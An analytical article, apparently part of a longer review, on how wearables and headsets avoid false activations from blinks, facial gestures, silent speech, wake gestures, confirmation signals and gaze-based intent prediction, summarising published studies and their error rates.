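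Accepting only long blinks may not solve the problem, because the evidence that people naturally blink for longer on purpose is poor. Spontaneous blinks typically last 100 to 150 milliseconds, though the text-entry study gives a range of 100 to 400 for blinks in general. The gaze-and-blink study distinguishes two kinds of voluntary blink, one long and one firm but brief, and concludes that duration alone can't identify a deliberate blink.

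In *Perceptual Thresholds for Radial Optic Flow Distortion in Near-Eye Stereoscopic Displays* (2024), ten people blinked whenever a red dot appeared in a headset, and these prompted blinks were shorter on average than their other blinks, the opposite of what designers might hope. The median length of all their blinks was about 120 milliseconds. However, the participants had no reason to make their blinks obvious to a machine, and someone who knows that a device needs a half-second blink can presumably produce one. The device would then rely on an unnatural movement that the wearer has to learn, and it would still have to reject drowsy blinks and eyes closed against the sun.

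The size of a blink may be a better clue. *Single-channel EOG-based human-machine interface with exploratory assessments using harmonic source separation* (2022) cites an earlier comparison in which the closing phase of the blink had a larger range when people blinked voluntarily. But a difference between averages doesn't show how much voluntary and involuntary blinks overlap. The paper also cites research that found no statistical difference between spontaneous blinks and reflex blinks caused by something touching the eye.

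Other designs use the blink only in combination with something rarer. In the smartwatch system that Wang and Grossman (2020), in *BlyncSync*, built, a blink counts only if it starts and ends at almost the same time as a touch on the watch. Blinks at any other moment do nothing. Chance matches remain possible. As an invented example, suppose the two had only to start within 100 milliseconds of each other. With 17 spontaneous blinks a minute spread evenly over time, the chance that an ordinary touch coincides with one is about

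$$\frac{17}{60} \times 0.2 \approx 6\%$$

Requiring both to end together as well would lower this. The remaining errors happen while the wearer is already using the watch, so they are easier to notice.

More elaborate eye gestures are rarer than blinks, but researchers still need to count how often they occur in daily life. In *EyeGesener*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested glasses that use sound to recognise eight eye gestures, and reported a false alarm rate of 0.03 with data from 16 people. The number of false activations per hour at that rate depends on how often the glasses have a chance to err.

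### Eyebrows and smiles

Raising the eyebrows looks more promising as a switch. With the eyebrow switch described earlier, the *VergeIO* glasses wrongly accepted 0.005% of windows as commands during eating, 0.015% during reading and none during a walk with conversation.

The walking result is the most encouraging, because people often raise their eyebrows when they talk. But the test was small and short, so the rates depend on very few events. They also describe the two signals together, so a stray eyebrow movement caused a false command only if the glasses then misread an eye movement as a command. The test doesn't show what would happen if the eyebrow raise alone were the command.

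No published false activation rate seems to exist for smiles used as a switch. The rate would probably depend more on whether the user is with other people than on the hardware, because people smile at each other. Testing a smile switch on someone alone in a laboratory would therefore make it look much better than it is.

### A face detector on the road

The most useful recent measurement comes from *MagFace* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes cycling glasses that recognise six facial gestures. Pieces of magnetic silicone move with the skin, and four magnetometers on the frame measure the change in the magnetic field 30 times a second. The glasses need only one minute of training data. Wang and colleagues first tested them with 15 people in different cycling scenarios, then with eight people in strong light, in wind, on bumpy roads and uphill. Another 14 people then used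 the live system outside controlled conditions.

Gao and colleagues describe how the software limits false activations:

1. A gate decides whether the face is making any gesture at all.
2. If it is, the software classifies the movement repeatedly and takes a vote over time.
3. After a gesture, the software locks and accepts nothing more until it detects a neutral face again.

The lock stops one long grimace from counting as several commands. It can't prevent the first false activation, and a rider who wants to repeat a command has to relax their face first. If the software mistook a squint for a gesture, a rider facing a low sun might be unable to give any commands until they stopped squinting.

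Even with all three steps, Gao and colleagues report 4.07 false activations an hour over 14 hours, or about 57 in total. Many happened when riders turned their heads because of traffic. Wang and colleagues call the system "interference-resistant", but the interference they list is physical, such as vibration, sweat and changes in temperature. Looking over a shoulder for a car is different because the rider does it on purpose, and it moves any sensor attached to the face.

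One false activation every fifteen minutes is far better than one every five seconds, although the activities and gestures differ too much for a direct comparison. Whether it is good enough depends on how often people use the glasses. If a cyclist gave ten commands an hour and the glasses recognised them all, the four false activations would still make up about 29% of the total, which a rider might accept for skipping songs.

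Fourteen hours is less than a full day for one person, and cyclists don't normally eat while riding and talk less than people at a dinner table. A count over several ordinary days, including meals and conversations, would be much better evidence about glasses that people wear from morning to night. Participants in the studies that reported ages were mostly in their twenties, and the results could be very different for somebody with a tremor, tics or facial palsy.

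### Silent speech

Silent-speech devices could have an advantage over other face detectors, because a sentence is much more distinctive than a blink or a grimace. Chewing, for example, is unlikely to be mistaken for a request for directions. The risk is that the device will respond to real words that aren't meant for it, such as the sentences some people mouth while proofreading.

When a maker says that such a device reads only intended speech, one possible meaning is that it can't pick up private thoughts. That is plausible for the tooth clip, radar glasses and headphones described earlier, because they detect physical movement or vibration, and someone who thinks a sentence without moving their mouth produces little of either.

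The claim may also mean that the device ignores words the wearer mouths without addressing it. A test of word recognition accuracy can't support that, because better recognition makes a false activation more likely when someone mouths "send it" while rehearsing a conversation.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this second claim for any of the three devices. Researchers could easily collect one by having volunteers wear the device while they proofread, sing, eat and whisper to a friend, without giving any commands, and counting how often it responded. Until someone does, buyers can't know whether the device will act on words they mouth to themselves.

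## How much does a separate start or confirmation signal help?

Requiring a separate start or confirmation signal can remove nearly all false activations. In an office recording from 2014, a gesture detector produced about 138 false activations in an hour without a start gesture and about one with it. But detectors often miss the extra signal, so people have to repeat it, and it protects them for less of the time than one would expect from these numbers.

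### What each design prevents

A *start signal* switches command reading on. Phone assistants have long used wake phrases such as "Hey Siri" for this. Until the device detects the signal, it ignores everything the person does, which prevents false activations when nobody is using it.

With a *held action*, the person holds a gesture or touch, such as a half-closed pinch or a finger on a touchscreen, for as long as they want to give commands. The device stops accepting commands when they let go. This prevents the errors that a start signal can cause when the device is still accepting commands after the person has finished.

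A *second channel* splits a command between two parts of the body. For example, a person picks an item by looking at it and confirms the choice with their fingers. Looking alone selects nothing, so the device doesn't need a dwell time. Many stray hand movements become harmless too. A cook who pinches salt while looking at the soup selects nothing, unless the headset is showing a button there.

*Investigating the Effect of Encumbrance on Gaze- and Touch-based Target Acquisition* tested GazeTouch, a phone technique in which the person looks at a target and touches anywhere on the screen. The phone registers which target they are looking at and selects it when they lift their finger.

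### A start gesture in a busy office

In *Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition on Existing Devices*, Nandakumar, Kellogg and Gollakota (2014) detected arm gestures with ordinary laptops. One laptop sent Wi-Fi packets and another measured their strength. An arm moving within about a foot of the receiver reflects part of the signal, which makes the received strength rise and fall. The peaks grow during a push towards the receiver and shrink during a pull. During a "lever" gesture, they grow, shrink and grow again.

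The lever was the start gesture. Nandakumar and colleagues put the receiver on a desk in a shared office and recorded for 60 minutes while the 13 occupants typed, ate and moved around.

| Start gesture | False events per minute | False events in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | about 138 |
| One lever | 0.02 | about 1 |
| Two levers | 0.0 | 0 |

The drop from 138 to one is far too large to be luck, but the drop from one to zero could easily be luck. Even if false events happened at random at an average of three an hour, about one hour in twenty would contain none ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$). One recording in one office therefore can't show that two levers are safer than one.

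Two lever gestures in a row are almost certainly harder to recognize than one. In a separate test with six people, the software correctly identified 92% of levers made on request in front of the receiver. If its errors are independent, it would identify both levers about 85% of the time. Nandakumar and colleagues don't report how often the software missed a start gesture.

The recording also says nothing about the time after a real start gesture, because nobody was trying to control the laptop. Once the device is reading commands, the start gesture no longer protects the user:

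$$\text{false activations after real starts} = \text{rate while open} \times \text{time open}$$

Suppose somebody gives ten commands an hour and the device stays open for ten seconds each time, for a total of 100 seconds. At 2.3 false activations a minute, it would produce nearly four an hour. If it stayed open for a minute each time, it would produce 23. The real rate could be lower, since people probably avoid other movements while giving a command, but a start signal works well only if the device closes again soon.

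### A finger snap during everyday activities

The best test of a start signal for a wearable comes from Eddy, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations*. Twenty people wore the Myo Armband, a discontinued consumer device that reads muscle signals from the forearm. They gave commands by bending the wrist either way and opening or closing the hand. A finger snap turned command reading on, and a second snap turned it off.

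The snap detector worked as follows:

1. The wearer snapped their fingers 20 times to provide examples.
2. Every 50 milliseconds, the software compared the latest second of muscle activity with all 20 examples. It used dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes a recording in time so that a slow snap can still match a quick one.
3. If the average difference was below a threshold, the software counted a match.
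4. It took a majority vote over five comparisons before it switched modes and played a sound.

The wearer spent a minute imitating everyday activities and making movements that might fool the detector, such as tapping or waving the fingers. The researchers then chose a threshold that rejected all of them.

The participants then walked on a treadmill, wrote, typed, drove in a simulator and used a phone, for two minutes each. Every 30 seconds, they got a prompt to use the armband. In one task they steered a small robot around a course, and in the other they dismissed an alarm. Each person did all five activities with both tasks, for a total of 20 minutes.

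Eddy and colleagues later ran the command software on these recordings as if there had been no start signal. Except during walking, it detected a command more often than not, so the robot would have wandered around the room. Rejecting uncertain detections barely helped, because it separated commands from everyday movements only slightly better than random guessing.

With the snap, false activations nearly disappeared, and 18 of the 20 participants had none. The detector recognised 81.1% of snaps in the robot task and 75.1% in the alarm task. At 75.1%, someone would need about 53 snaps to switch modes 40 times. Dismissing an alarm took a snap before and a snap after, and the detector would recognise both on the first try in about 56% of cases.

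The alarm task was simpler, yet the detector missed more snaps in it. Eddy and colleagues suggest that people snapped less consistently because they were still occupied with the other activity. That matters for wearables because their main attraction is that people can use them while doing something else.

These rates leave out two participants. One had 141 missed snaps and reported muscle fatigue. The other had seven false activations, which Eddy and colleagues attribute to a threshold set too loosely. It was reasonable to examine these people separately, but a buyer could have the same problems. A minute of practice can't guarantee a safe threshold, because a detector that errs once every few minutes will often make no mistakes in that minute. With everyone included, the detector had at least eight false activations in about 6.7 hours of activities, or slightly more than one an hour.

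Participants said they preferred missed snaps to false activations. One said that rejecting some deliberate snaps was like the "casing on the big red button", an added protection against accidents. But most of them had experienced only misses, so they were comparing a small nuisance with false activations they had to imagine. Many also said that several misses in a row were frustrating. Another participant worried about the noise of snapping around other people.

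A quieter gesture might work as well. The researchers recorded seven alternatives, including a double finger tap and a roll of the wrist, and tested them on the same recordings of everyday activity. Only two of the seven differed significantly from each other in how well the software separated them from ordinary movement. Nobody used these gestures to control anything, so the software could miss more of them in practice.

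### Knowing whether the device is listening

When a snap switches command reading both on and off, a detector that misses a quarter of snaps will also miss about a quarter of those meant to switch it off. A wearer who doesn't notice that the sound is missing then goes back to typing with command reading still on. A false start also leaves command reading on, so it can lead to many unwanted actions before anyone notices.

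Sounds help only if the wearer hears them and remembers what they mean. Separate signals for "on" and "off" would at least stop an accidental "off" signal from waking the device. The device could also stop accepting commands automatically after a set time. The original Myo software did this two seconds after its start signal, a double finger tap that reviewers found too sensitive and sometimes hard to trigger. A short time limit also causes more missed commands. In the assistant study by Ma and colleagues described earlier, most failed attempts to speak happened because the assistant had already stopped listening.

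A held action makes the mode easier to remember, because the person can feel their hand holding it. But it occupies part of the body, and the sensor has to recognise the hold continuously, so a brief tracking fault can end it.

*PinchCatcher* (2025) tested a separate signal for selecting several objects in a headset. In some of its techniques, the wearer keeps thumb and finger half closed to stay in selection mode while their eyes move between objects. Several participants still had tracking errors and found the system too sensitive, perhaps because people's hands and ways of pinching differ. Techniques that used a quick pinch for each object produced many errors, partly because people sometimes pinched before their eyes reached the object. When selecting one object, they could try again, but when selecting several, they also had to remove the wrong one.

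### Confirming with a nod

In the game study by Severitt and colleagues described earlier, 52 people searched for a letter among flying robots and selected it by gaze. To confirm a selection with a nod, players looked at the robot and then dipped their head by an amount they had set themselves. They made 114 wrong selections with the nod and 171 with dwell alone. The nod was also slightly faster, at 1.99 seconds per correct target compared with 2.05 for dwell, because a quick nod replaced the wait. Players rated the nod the most physically demanding of the four methods.

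The gap may be partly due to practice, because everyone played with dwell first, to learn the game, and then used the other methods in random order.

*A Real-Time Error Prevention System for Gaze-Based Interaction in Virtual Reality* (Severitt, Castner and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the game, in which the order of all the methods was random. The analysis covered 37 players, who spent two and a half minutes on each method without any error-prevention software. The median player made 22 wrong selections with dwell and none with a nod. A third method, in which the head also had to point at the target, had a median of eight.

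A nod helped in both studies, but by very different amounts. This is probably partly because players chose their own dwell time in the first study, while in the second it was fixed at 0.4 seconds. A second channel looks most helpful when compared with a dwell time that suits users poorly, so a fair comparison should let people adjust both methods.

In the safest method in the first study, a small moving ball appeared beside the target, and the player confirmed the selection by following the ball with their eyes. Players made only 21 wrong selections this way, but each target took 2.67 seconds, and only three of the 52 players preferred this method.

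### Confirming with a sound

With EyeTAP, people select whatever they are looking at by making a mouth sound, such as a tongue click. The software treats any pulse above a set loudness from a headset microphone as a mouse click. Parisay, Poullis and Kersten (2020), in *EyeTAP*, compared it with a 500-millisecond dwell, with saying the word "select", and with a mouse. The 33 participants aimed at ribbon-shaped and circular targets and also picked numbered buttons from a dense grid.

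| | Dwell | Mouth sound | Saying "select" | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ribbons | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Error rate, circles | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Seconds per target, ribbons | 0.60 | 1.79 | 2.01 | 0.68 |
| Seconds per target, circles | 0.64 | 1.58 | 2.12 | 0.73 |
| Seconds for eight buttons in the grid | 11.2 | 20.0 | 26.9 | 8.0 |

EyeTAP's mouth sound was clearly more accurate than dwell only in the ribbon test. In the circle test, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and in the grid test EyeTAP produced the most errors of any method. It also took two to three times as long as dwell in the ribbon and circle tests. Parisay and colleagues call EyeTAP a "robust and effective solution" to the Midas touch problem, which is more than these results support.

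The grid shows one reason the sound didn't help more. Its buttons filled the screen, and errors clustered towards the right and bottom, where eye trackers tend to be less accurate. A sound can confirm that the person wants to select something, but it can't correct the selection if the tracker has picked the neighbouring button.

The tests also included almost no time when people were only reading or looking around, which is when a second channel helps most, so they could make EyeTAP look worse than it would be in daily use. But a detector that responds to any loud pulse might accept a cough or a laugh, and the tests don't show how often that would happen.

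### Confirming with a second glance

People who can't easily use their hands or voice can confirm with their eyes alone. *DualGaze* (Mohan, Goh and colleagues, 2018) describes a headset interface that shows a small flag next to an object when the user looks at it. The flag appears where their gaze has just passed, so they have to look back to confirm. People are less likely to look back by accident than to keep looking in the same direction. In a gaze-typing test, DualGaze was significantly more accurate than selection by fixation, at a comparable speed.

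A similar design did worse in a later test. In *Performance Analysis of Saccades for Primary and Confirmatory Target Selection* (Mutasim, Batmaz and colleagues, 2022), 12 people selected targets around a circle. In one condition, looking at a target revealed a confirmation button that required a glance back. In another, the button lay further along the path the eyes were already taking. The third condition used a 300-millisecond dwell, and the fourth used a press of the space bar.

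Dwell had the fewest errors, followed by the onward glance, the return glance and the space bar. Confirming with a return glance was quick, but participants took longer to reach the next target, 597 milliseconds compared with 422 for dwell. They also rated the return glance as more work, at 46 out of 100 compared with 28 for dwell.

This result doesn't show that a short dwell is safer than a second glance, because the highlighted target told participants where to look. They made a mistake with dwell only if they rested their eyes on something else for 300 milliseconds. Ordinary fixations often last that long, so someone reading a menu would constantly select items by accident. If selection required a second glance, they could look at every item without selecting any. But people also look back and forth when they compare two prices, so the second glance needs to be tested with people who are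 comparing items without choosing any.

### When the eyes and hands fall out of step

The space bar had the most errors in that test, even though a keyboard doesn't register a scratch as a key press. Mutasim and colleagues suggest that people pressed it before their eyes reached the target or after they had left. Gaze with pinch has the same weakness, because the eyes often move on while the fingers are still closing.

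Collins, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky and Magnetic*, tried two ways to correct for mistimed pinches on Samsung's Galaxy XR headset. For late pinches, the "sticky" aid kept the selection on a target for 50 milliseconds after the eyes had left it. For early pinches, the "magnetic" aid added a zone around each target and counted a pinch as a hit if the gaze was inside that zone.

Neither aid significantly changed the final error rate. The magnetic aid corrected an average of 39 errors per session, but participants seem to have made more errors when using it. They pinched earlier and farther from the target, presumably because they had learned that the headset would compensate. This worked with well-spaced targets, but on a crowded display it could lead users to select a neighbouring item.

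The evidence is thin. The study analysed nine experienced users, after technical faults removed the data of six others. Oddly, the two aids together corrected fewer than three errors per session, although the magnetic aid alone corrected 39. Collins and colleagues don't explain the difference. The study is a good reason to measure how people adapt to error correction, but it isn't enough to reject either aid.

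If a person pinches after their eyes have left the target, software can look up where they were looking a moment earlier. If they pinch before their eyes reach the target, a fast menu that must respond at once has to predict where their eyes will land. An agent about to start a task that will take several minutes can wait a third of a second to see where they land. It still can't be sure which item the person meant, so it should ask if more than one is plausible.

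Errors also increase when the whole body is moving. *GazeTune* (2026) compared ways to drag and drop objects by gaze and found that gaze with pinch was acceptable when people were stationary, but drop errors rose sharply when they were moving. Replacing the pinch doesn't necessarily help. In *A Hands-free Spatial Selection and Interaction Technique using Gaze and Blink Input*, confirming with a blink took about as long as confirming with a pinch but produced significantly more selection errors.

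Even a perfectly timed pinch confirms only what the person was looking at. Someone who pinches on a flight may want to see its details, but the agent could take the pinch as permission to buy a ticket. A second channel gives the agent more evidence that the person meant to select the flight, but no evidence that they agreed to the purchase. To get that agreement, the agent has to state the booking and its price before it asks for confirmation. The confirming act should also be hard to do by accident, like the button press that Apple requires for payments on the Vision Pro.

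## Can software recognise intention from the movement itself?

Software can often tell from a person's eye movements whether they mean to select something, even without earlier data from that person. But this works mainly in tasks like those it was trained on. In one test on unfamiliar tasks, it did little better than guessing.

Unlike start signals and confirmations, intent recognition doesn't require an extra action from the person. It relies on the idea that deliberate and incidental movements differ in timing and context. For example, someone about to select an item may scan several, settle on one and then hold their gaze steadier than someone who is only looking. Software can use such differences before a selection to predict whether the person intends it. It can also use the person's reaction just afterwards, which may show that the selection was a mistake.

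### Predicting a selection

David-John, Peacock and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 15 people choosing items in a virtual pantry (*Towards Gaze-Based Prediction of the Intent to Interact in Virtual Reality*, 2021). They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict when a selection was about to start. The most useful clues were how fast the eyes moved, the pattern of their jumps, and whether the person was scanning broadly or examining one thing.

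*GazeIntent* (Narkar, Michalak and colleagues, 2024) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.12 for its model. This is roughly the model's average precision (the share of detections that are right) across all possible thresholds, so most of the moments it flagged were not the start of a selection. That can still be well above chance if selections are rare, but it is far too low for an agent to act on. The best clues also differed from person to person, and the model never ran live.

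*MIDAS* (Festor, Shafti and colleagues, 2022) collected much more data, using real objects. Sixteen people in eye-tracking glasses sat at a table with a banana, a bottle, a bowl, a cup, a doughnut and an orange. A computer voice told them either to handle an object or to inspect objects to answer a question, such as whether the bottle or the bowl was heavier. This produced 13,679 trials, half of each kind.

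Two simple models that used only which part of an object people looked at were right 51% and 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The order and timing of the eye movements were much more informative. A neural network that processed them as a sequence was right 91.9% of the time, and a version tested on people it hadn't trained on reached 91.1%. Accuracy rose from 65% after 600 milliseconds to about 92% after 3.3 seconds, which is too slow for a menu but fast enough for an agent that is about to order groceries.

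Some of this accuracy may come from the wording of the tasks. The inspection questions named two objects, which gave people a reason to look back and forth, while the handling instructions named only one. Festor and colleagues checked for this by training models only on the distance between the gaze and the target object, and concluded the effect wasn't significant. But one of those models was right 77% of the time, well above chance.

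A bigger problem with applying the result to commands is that people only imagined handling the object in nearly half of the handling trials, and the network learned to treat these trials like the real ones. Treating them alike makes sense for a robot arm that helps someone who can't move their own arm, which is one of the uses the researchers have in mind. But most people who reach for a banana want to pick it up themselves, and someone who imagines doing something may not want an agent to do it for them.

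### A live test in a game

Shevtsova, Yashin and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Gaze-Based Interaction in a Visually Rich and Dynamic Environment*, tested prediction while people were using it. Fifteen people played a game in which they moved coloured balls around a board by gaze to form lines of one colour. In the ordinary version, looking at a ball for 500 milliseconds selected it. In the other version, software first estimated whether the player meant to select the ball:

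1. A gaze classifier used small details of the eye movement, such as how much the gaze wandered and how often the eye made tiny jumps.
2. A context classifier used the state of the board, such as whether moving the ball could help to complete a line.
3. The software averaged the two probabilities. It selected the ball if the average was high and ignored the look if it was low.
4. About 30% of looks fell in between. For these, the software selected the ball only if the player kept looking for 700 milliseconds.

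The players spent the first day getting used to the game, and their play also provided data for training personal classifiers. On the second day, the share of unintended selections was nearly three times lower with the classifiers than without them. Players made about as many intentional moves per minute in both versions, but needed fewer actions to clear each ball with the classifiers.

Gaze and context together predicted intentions better than either alone. The extra wait is sensible because it slows only the uncertain cases. But context is a risky clue for an agent, because a player who is still considering a good move looks at the same ball as one who has decided to make it. Someone who wants to make an odd move may also have to look for longer or try again.

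Shevtsova and colleagues counted a selection as intended if the player moved the ball immediately afterwards, which let them label the data without interrupting the game. This method doesn't show what the player wanted when the software ignored a look, so the live test has no direct count of missed commands. The number of moves per minute stayed steady, which suggests that few were missed.

### Reading the reaction to a mistake

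People often react when a computer does something unexpected, and in 2022 Peacock and colleagues tested whether the reaction shows in eye movements. They inserted false selections into a virtual-reality task and, as Narkar and colleagues describe, used eye movements to predict when the person noticed one. According to Severitt and colleagues, this work showed that software can detect errors between 50 and 550 milliseconds after a selection. *Implicit gaze research for XR systems* (2024) puts the earliest point for detecting user and system errors in this kind of task at 500 to 600 milliseconds. In either case, an agent could cancel a step before the person had time to object aloud, provided that it waits before doing anything it can't undo.

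*Towards spatial computing* (2025) reports that Sendhilnathan and colleagues tried to distinguish kinds of error by dividing gesture events into correctly recognised actions, recognition errors by the system and user errors. An agent would need to respond differently to the two kinds of error. If it mistook a scratch for a command, it should take no further action. If the person meant to give a command but picked the wrong item, the agent should help them correct the mistake, because they still want something.

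In 2022, Sendhilnathan and colleagues used a temporal convolutional network, a neural network that detects patterns over time, to classify user errors and predict intentions from raw gaze data. The results were well above chance. In 2025, they found that adding other kinds of input improved the classification of errors. Severitt and colleagues object that such systems work from a fixed list of error types and may not recognise errors outside it.

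This approach also depends on the person noticing the mistake. If glasses without a display send a message silently, the wearer has nothing to react to, so their eye movements don't change.

### Training only on correct selections

Severitt and colleagues trained software only on correct selections and had it treat anything unusual as a possible mistake, so they didn't need a list of errors. They tested the software in the robot game described earlier, in which the target was marked "C" and all the other robots "O".

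The check works as follows:

1. When the player selects a robot, the headset waits 200 milliseconds and then takes the last 37 gaze directions. At 90 readings a second, these cover about 200 milliseconds before the selection and 200 milliseconds after it.
2. The software converts them into 36 angular velocities, which measure how fast the eyes were turning. If $g_j$ is the gaze direction at time $t_j$, written as a vector of length 1, then

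$$v_j = \frac{180}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\arccos(g_j \cdot g_{j+1})}{t_{j+1} - t_j} \text{ degrees per second}$$

3. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, reconstructs the 36 values.
4. The software measures the average squared difference between the original values and the reconstruction. If it is above a threshold, the software cancels the selection.

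The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each selection method, using the correct selections of 52 people in the earlier version of the game. Each autoencoder reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The researchers set each threshold at the 95th percentile of the reconstruction error on the training selections, which by definition rejects 5% of them.

They recruited 41 new people but analysed the results of 37 because of technical problems with the other four. Each person played with and without the check.

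| | Dwell | Gaze with head | Nod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wrong selections without the check | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Median wrong selections with the check | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong selections caught | 93% | 82% | 61% |
| Correct selections rejected | 21% | 27% | 9% |
| Median score without the check | 435 | 745 | 787 |
| Median score with the check | 925 | 819 | 789 |

Wrong selections fell from 22 to one, but the software rejected far more than the 5% of correct selections it had rejected in the training data. Some increase was likely, because a network usually reconstructs its own training data better than new data. The new players may also have moved their eyes differently, partly because they could no longer choose the dwell time. The rejection rate in training was therefore a poor guide to the rate in use, even though the game was nearly the same.

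Players didn't seem to mind the rejections much. They rated their frustration low, and 31 of the 37 found the check helpful. Severitt and colleagues suggest this was because players were still looking at the robot and could select it again immediately. The scoring also favoured a strict check, since a wrong choice lost players 21 points and a right one earned at most 20. If the software ignored one command in five, that would be much more serious for someone trying to stop a machine.

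The study also counted a selection as wrong if the robot was marked "O" and correct if it was marked "C", whether or not the player intended it. Players who mistook an "O" for a "C" and selected it on purpose were therefore marked wrong, while a selection the software made when the player was still checking a "C" counted as correct. This is a reasonable substitute for measuring intention in a game where everyone wants the same target, but it doesn't show how the check would treat someone who wasn't trying to select anything. Severitt and colleagues expect dwell selection to work less well outside the game, where unintended fixations are more common.

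Shevtsova and colleagues raise a related concern about studies in which people search for an item. People tend to look longer at the item when they find it, and their pupils widen. Software trained on such data may therefore learn to recognise that someone has found an item rather than that they have decided to select it. A shopper who finds the right shoes may still decide not to buy them.

### Judging the scene as well as the movement

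Vision-language models, which interpret images together with text, can use the surrounding scene to recognise when a hand in front of the camera belongs to someone other than the user, which eye movements can't show.

In *GazeAgent*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for smart glasses. It keeps the eye tracker accurate rather than taking commands. It finds moments when the wearer must be looking at a particular spot, such as the opening of a cap while they pour detergent into it, then compares that spot with the tracker's estimate and corrects the difference.

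A simple detector first identifies moments when the head and gaze are steady and one of the wearer's hands is in view. A vision-language model then receives video frames from before, during and after each moment, along with measurements of head, gaze and hand movement. It decides whether the wearer is doing something that requires precise vision. The prompt includes an instruction not to let the measurements override clear evidence in the images.

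In one of the prompt's worked examples, the wearer watches a partner open a container of fruit. The wearer's gaze is steady and the detector has counted two of the wearer's hands, but the model should reject the event because the partner is opening the container. Even with this example, before the researchers trained it further on human judgments, the model in one case treated another person's pouring as the wearer's own. All five human annotators had rejected that event.

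Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on 1,212 possible events from recordings of everyday life. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the human verdict 81% of the time. Further training raised the agreement of a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 75% to 90%. In a separate study, ten people followed scripts containing 820 genuine events, and the simple detector also proposed 747 false ones. The further-trained model accepted 786 of the genuine events and 66 (about 9%) of the false ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model confused the wearer's hands with someone else's.

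These results make it plausible that a model could recognise that someone is pinching salt by detecting the salt in the scene. But GazeAgent's model detects actions that require precise vision, so it should accept both pouring detergent and tapping a phone. A command detector would have to accept only movements addressed to the agent. Researchers would need to train and test a model directly on this distinction, including cases where the scene provides few clues, such as a person demonstrating a gesture to a friend.

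Speed and memory limit how such a check could be used. The median judgment took 9.4 seconds with the model already loaded, which is too slow for opening a menu. An agent could instead run the check in the background while it prepares a booking, and use the result before it pays. The model also needed about 24 gigabytes of memory, far too much for a pair of glasses.

### New people and new tasks

New people are the easier problem. Festor and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on people outside the training data, and another study had a similar result. For *Dwell Selection with ML-based Intent Prediction Using Only Gaze Data*, Isomoto, Yamanaka and Shizuki (2022) asked 24 students to type letters, use a menu, match sentences to phrases, choose images and watch films. The software recorded a dwell whenever a student's gaze rested on a spot for 600 milliseconds. In the four selection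 tasks, the students then said whether they had meant to select something. The researchers counted every dwell during the films as unintended.

Their model used the preceding two seconds of eye movements and pupil changes to separate intended dwells from unintended ones. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random intended dwell scores higher than a random unintended one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

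| Test data | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| People and tasks both in the training data | 0.903 |
| New person, familiar tasks | 0.898 |
| New task, familiar people | 0.601 |

The model therefore worked well for a new student but poorly on a new task. Its worst result was 0.443, below chance, when it was trained on the other tasks and tested on sentence matching. This was also the selection task where people most needed help. They spent a lot of time reading and thinking, and 41% of their dwells were unintended, compared with under 1% when they typed letters.

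The results for new people also call for some caution. The students were all between 20 and 26, and everyone in Festor and colleagues' study was right-handed. In Severitt and colleagues' study, the error check worked almost perfectly for some players and much less well for others, even though they too were mostly young adults.

A model trained on varied enough data can still be useful in a new interface. Isomoto and colleagues gave 12 students a dictionary-like page with keys, labels, pictures and films. When people had to search for a target or study it, 89% of selections by ordinary dwell were unwanted. Requiring a steadier gaze reduced this to 64%, and adding the model reduced it to 24%. The model worked about as well for the six students who were new to the model. But the page used much the same elements as the training tasks, so this was an easier test than a completely new activity.

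Narkar and colleagues tried a safer way to use an uncertain prediction. GazeIntent never blocks a selection. It only shortens the dwell time when the software thinks the person intends to select:

$$\text{dwell time} = (1 - S) \times \text{normal dwell time}$$

Here $S$ runs from 0, when there is no sign of intention, to 1, when selection is immediate. If the model misses a real intention, the person only has to wait the normal time. The drawback is that a long stare still selects something, even if it looks nothing like a command.

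The model learned from people solving arithmetic problems and reached an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1 on recorded data. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real selections detected. Sixteen people, half of whom had supplied training data, then used the model live. Five of the eight new users preferred GazeIntent to ordinary dwell for arithmetic, but the new users preferred ordinary dwell for selecting circles and solving a sliding puzzle.

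Narkar and colleagues argue that the model transferred to new tasks because people made more selections with it. In the puzzle, the eight returning users averaged 192 selections with the general model and 69 with ordinary dwell. But the count doesn't separate wanted selections from unwanted ones, and seven of the eight preferred ordinary dwell for the puzzle, so many of the extra selections may have been mistakes.

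### When commands or mistakes are rare

During the films, Isomoto and colleagues recorded 10,586 unintended dwells in four hours, or about 2,650 an hour. The films had no buttons, so these dwells were only chances for a false activation. At a strict setting, the model trained on all five tasks accepted 10% of unintended dwells and 70% of intended ones. If every spot on the screen were selectable and those rates held, a person who gave ten commands in an hour would have seven recognised, and the model would also produce about 265 false activations.

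Checking for errors after a selection has the opposite problem, because it cancels too many real commands when mistakes are rare. The results from Severitt and colleagues make it possible to estimate this. The check judged 82.9% of all dwell selections correctly. If $w$ is the share of selections that were wrong, then

$$0.794\,(1 - w) + 0.928\,w = 0.829$$

which gives $w \approx 0.26$. The same calculation for nodding gives about 0.01. Out of 1,000 dwell selections, the check would cancel about 240 mistakes and 150 correct selections. Out of 1,000 nods, it would cancel about six mistakes and 90 correct selections. A check that is well worth having with a short dwell time is therefore mostly a nuisance once people confirm with a nod.

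None of these studies tested commands given a few times an hour. Narkar and colleagues trained their model on one to nine selections a minute and tested it on tasks with 20 to 40. An intent score is likely to be most useful just after a start signal, when the person probably wants something and the software mainly has to work out what.

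## What may an agent do with a signal that was not a command?

An agent can reasonably use a glance to work out what a person is asking about, but a glance is poor grounds for doing something they haven't asked for. Suppose someone in a shop looks at a pair of shoes and asks, "How much are these?" The agent can use the glance to tell which shoes they mean. If they had said nothing, the agent could still take the glance as a sign that they want the shoes, but that would be a poor reason to order them.

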